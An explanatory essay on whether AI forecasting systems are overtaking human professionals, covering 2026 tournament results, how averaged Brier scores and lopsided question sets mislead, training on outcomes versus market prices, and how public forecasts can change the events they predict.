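The professionals' lead has shrunk from 20 points to almost nothing in about a year, and neither 2026 difference is statistically significant. The intervals are from Metaculus, and the summer result is from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026).

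Individually, four of the ten human professionals still beat every bot in the summer season, but the professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the bot team made it worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

The Metaculus Cup, another contest on the site, is open to anyone. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows a bot in first place on 20 August, with 661 points to the leading human's 621. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. The Cup has only about fifty questions a season, so it is a poor way to tell skill from luck. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now "equal or beat" the best human forecasters on traditional questions. The team results are consistent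 with "equal", but the evidence for "beat" is not yet secure.

These results would look much the same whether AI was about to stop improving at the error floor or about to surpass human forecasters. In July 2026, Alexander expected evidence of which would happen to begin appearing within a year and to be decisive within two.

### What an average score hides

A forecasting test's score is an average over questions that may have very different amounts of irreducible error. Suppose half the questions in a test have a true probability of 80% and the other half 99%. The ideal forecaster's expected Brier score is (0.16 + 0.0099)/2, or about 0.085, which is close to the superforecasters' 0.081. If nine-tenths of the questions were at 99% and the rest at 80%, that expected score would be about 0.025. A score of 0.081 could therefore mean that a forecaster is doing about as well as possible or that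 most of their error is avoidable, depending on the mix of questions.

The choice of score also affects how much each ability counts. In an example from Paleka and colleagues that mixes rare events with coin flips, a forecaster who predicted every rare event perfectly had a Brier score of 0.125, and one who was only somewhat better than chance on the coin flips scored about 0.10 (lower is better). Log loss nearly removes that difference. If the second forecaster scores 0.15 on the coin flips by making calibrated forecasts of 82% or 18%, the two forecasters' average log losses are 0.50 and 0.49 bits. Both scores put the second forecaster ahead, but someone who cares about pandemics or coups might reasonably prefer the first.

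Real question sets are lopsided too. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a count of 6,402 ForecastBench questions in which just over half concern security and defence, and nearly all of those come from a single database of armed conflict. Polymarket, a prediction market that supplies some of the other questions, leans towards sport and cryptocurrency prices. A system could therefore score well on average by being good at extrapolating conflict statistics, which would be little evidence of how well it forecasts elections.

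Many of the outcomes in a test also depend on one another. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a careful forecaster asked about policies in 2025 would have averaged over both possible winners. A reckless one could have assumed one winner and answered every question on that basis, with about an even chance of an excellent score. If dozens of systems each make such a bet, the leader is probably one that guessed right. The winner of a 2022 contest said they had aimed to maximise their chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer.

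Finally, some recorded answers are wrong. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for questions written by a program and settled by an AI search tool. If 3% of answers are reversed, the lowest expected Brier score a forecaster can get is 0.03 × 0.97, or about 0.03, even for an event that certainly won't happen. Researchers can remove this error with better checking, as they did with mislabelled photographs.

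### Learning from events that happen once

To forecast better than people, AI systems need a better source to learn from than human forecasts. Developers don't have the true probabilities of events, so they have to train on either human forecasts or actual outcomes, which are noisy.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much the noise matters by using school mathematics problems in place of forecasting questions. Levy trained a small language model in three ways on problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75. In the first, the model earned more reward the closer it came to the right answer. In the second, Levy treated the answer as a percentage and tossed a weighted coin. If the answer was 40, there was a 40% chance that the model would be rewarded for being close to 100 and a 60% chance that it would be rewarded for being close to 0. The third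 version rewarded only the correct format, so the model learned nothing about the problems from its reward.

| Reward based on | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| The right answer | about 75% |
| One coin toss per problem | about 65% on average |
| Format only | about 67.5% |

The coin-toss version simulates forecasting, where a developer sees one outcome but never the probability. After 512 problems, this training had usually made results slightly worse.

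Learning from single outcomes may still be possible. The reward was a proper score, so luck should cancel out over enough problems, but this takes a long time. Estimating a single 50% probability to within about 5 percentage points takes 100 outcomes. Levy thinks learning from outcomes probably works but is orders of magnitude slower. In a note added in October 2026, Levy says a fault in the training method weakens these results. The method divided rewards by their standard deviation, which other researchers had since found to make models overconfident about chance events.

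The same difficulty appeared with real questions. When Levy rewarded models for matching the outcomes of past events, they ended up predicting 50% every time. Rewarding them for matching Polymarket's current prices worked much better. Even the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came to match those prices more closely than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024.

Training a forecasting model on market prices works well up to a point, because each price combines what many traders know and so reflects far less luck than a single outcome. But a model that learns to reproduce prices perfectly also reproduces the traders' mistakes, so it will stop improving at the market's level of accuracy, however low the irreducible error is. To improve further, it has to learn from outcomes, and there are few of those for rare events such as wars.

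### Telling a plateau from the floor

If AI forecasting systems stop improving in 2027 at about the level of the best professionals, Kapoor and Narayanan will have been right that AI could not do much better than people, at least for a while. They might still be wrong about the reason, because systems would also level off together if they copied market prices or all read the same news.

Levy's experiment produced a small plateau of this kind. Models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters all reached about the same accuracy. Levy suspected that the information was limiting them, because every model worked from the same few paragraphs of news about each question, and some of those paragraphs were wrong. With longer summaries, the small models improved somewhat and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved much more. The first plateau was therefore at most a limit on forecasting from those paragraphs, and the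 events could be forecast more accurately.

A plateau can also appear because the test is too small to register further progress. Suppose one forecaster is ideal and another is always 5 percentage points off, a gap of only 0.0025 in their expected Brier scores. If *d* is the size of the second forecaster's error and *v* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), the number of independent questions needed for the gap to reach two standard errors is

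$$n = \frac{16\,v}{d^2}.$$

For questions with a true probability of 80%, *v* is 0.16, and about 1,000 questions are needed. Metaculus reports that its spring 2026 tournament had 297 scored questions, so the tournament could easily have missed a difference of that size. Real outcomes often depend on one another, which makes the number needed in practice higher.

There would be better evidence for a floor if forecasters using different methods on the same questions and information reached the same score and did not improve with more time and computing power. Researchers could then try to predict the remaining errors from anything the forecasters were allowed to see, as Goel and colleagues did with the football market. Any attempt that succeeded on new questions would show that the forecasters had not reached the floor. If many serious attempts failed, the floor would probably be close, although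 everyone might still have missed a pattern.

Trading profits are a similar test of market prices. The founder of an AI forecasting company told Alexander that their system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. If that is true and not mainly luck, the error in the prices it traded against was well above the floor. The founder added that the system had already taken most of the easy profits, as one would expect if prices were improving.

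### Forecasts that change what they predict

All these tests assume that a forecast doesn't change the probability of the event. That is a safe assumption for eclipses, but a published forecast of a bank failure can frighten customers into withdrawing their money, and a warning of an invasion can lead the defenders to prepare and the attacker to call it off. The follow-up to Music Lab showed this effect on a small scale when false popularity rankings became partly true.

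Suppose that when a trusted forecaster publicly gives a bank a probability *q* of failing, its actual chance of failing becomes 0.1 + 0.8*q*. The only accurate forecast is 50%, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5, and it has an expected Brier score of 0.25. But a forecaster who announces that the bank will certainly fail raises the chance to 90% and expects a better score, 0.1. Announcing that it will certainly survive has the same expected score. The Brier score normally rewards honesty, but here it rewards a forecaster for pushing the bank toward failure or survival.

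A public forecast makes an event less likely when people respond by trying to prevent it. If a forecast of *q* made the chance of an invasion 0.9 − 0.6*q*, the only accurate public forecast would be about 56%. A forecaster who told a client "90%" privately and published nothing could be right, but publishing that figure in a newspaper would lower the chance to 36%. The lowest achievable error therefore depends on both what the forecaster knows and who hears the forecast. This effect may become harder to ignore as more governments and investors consult the same few AI systems.
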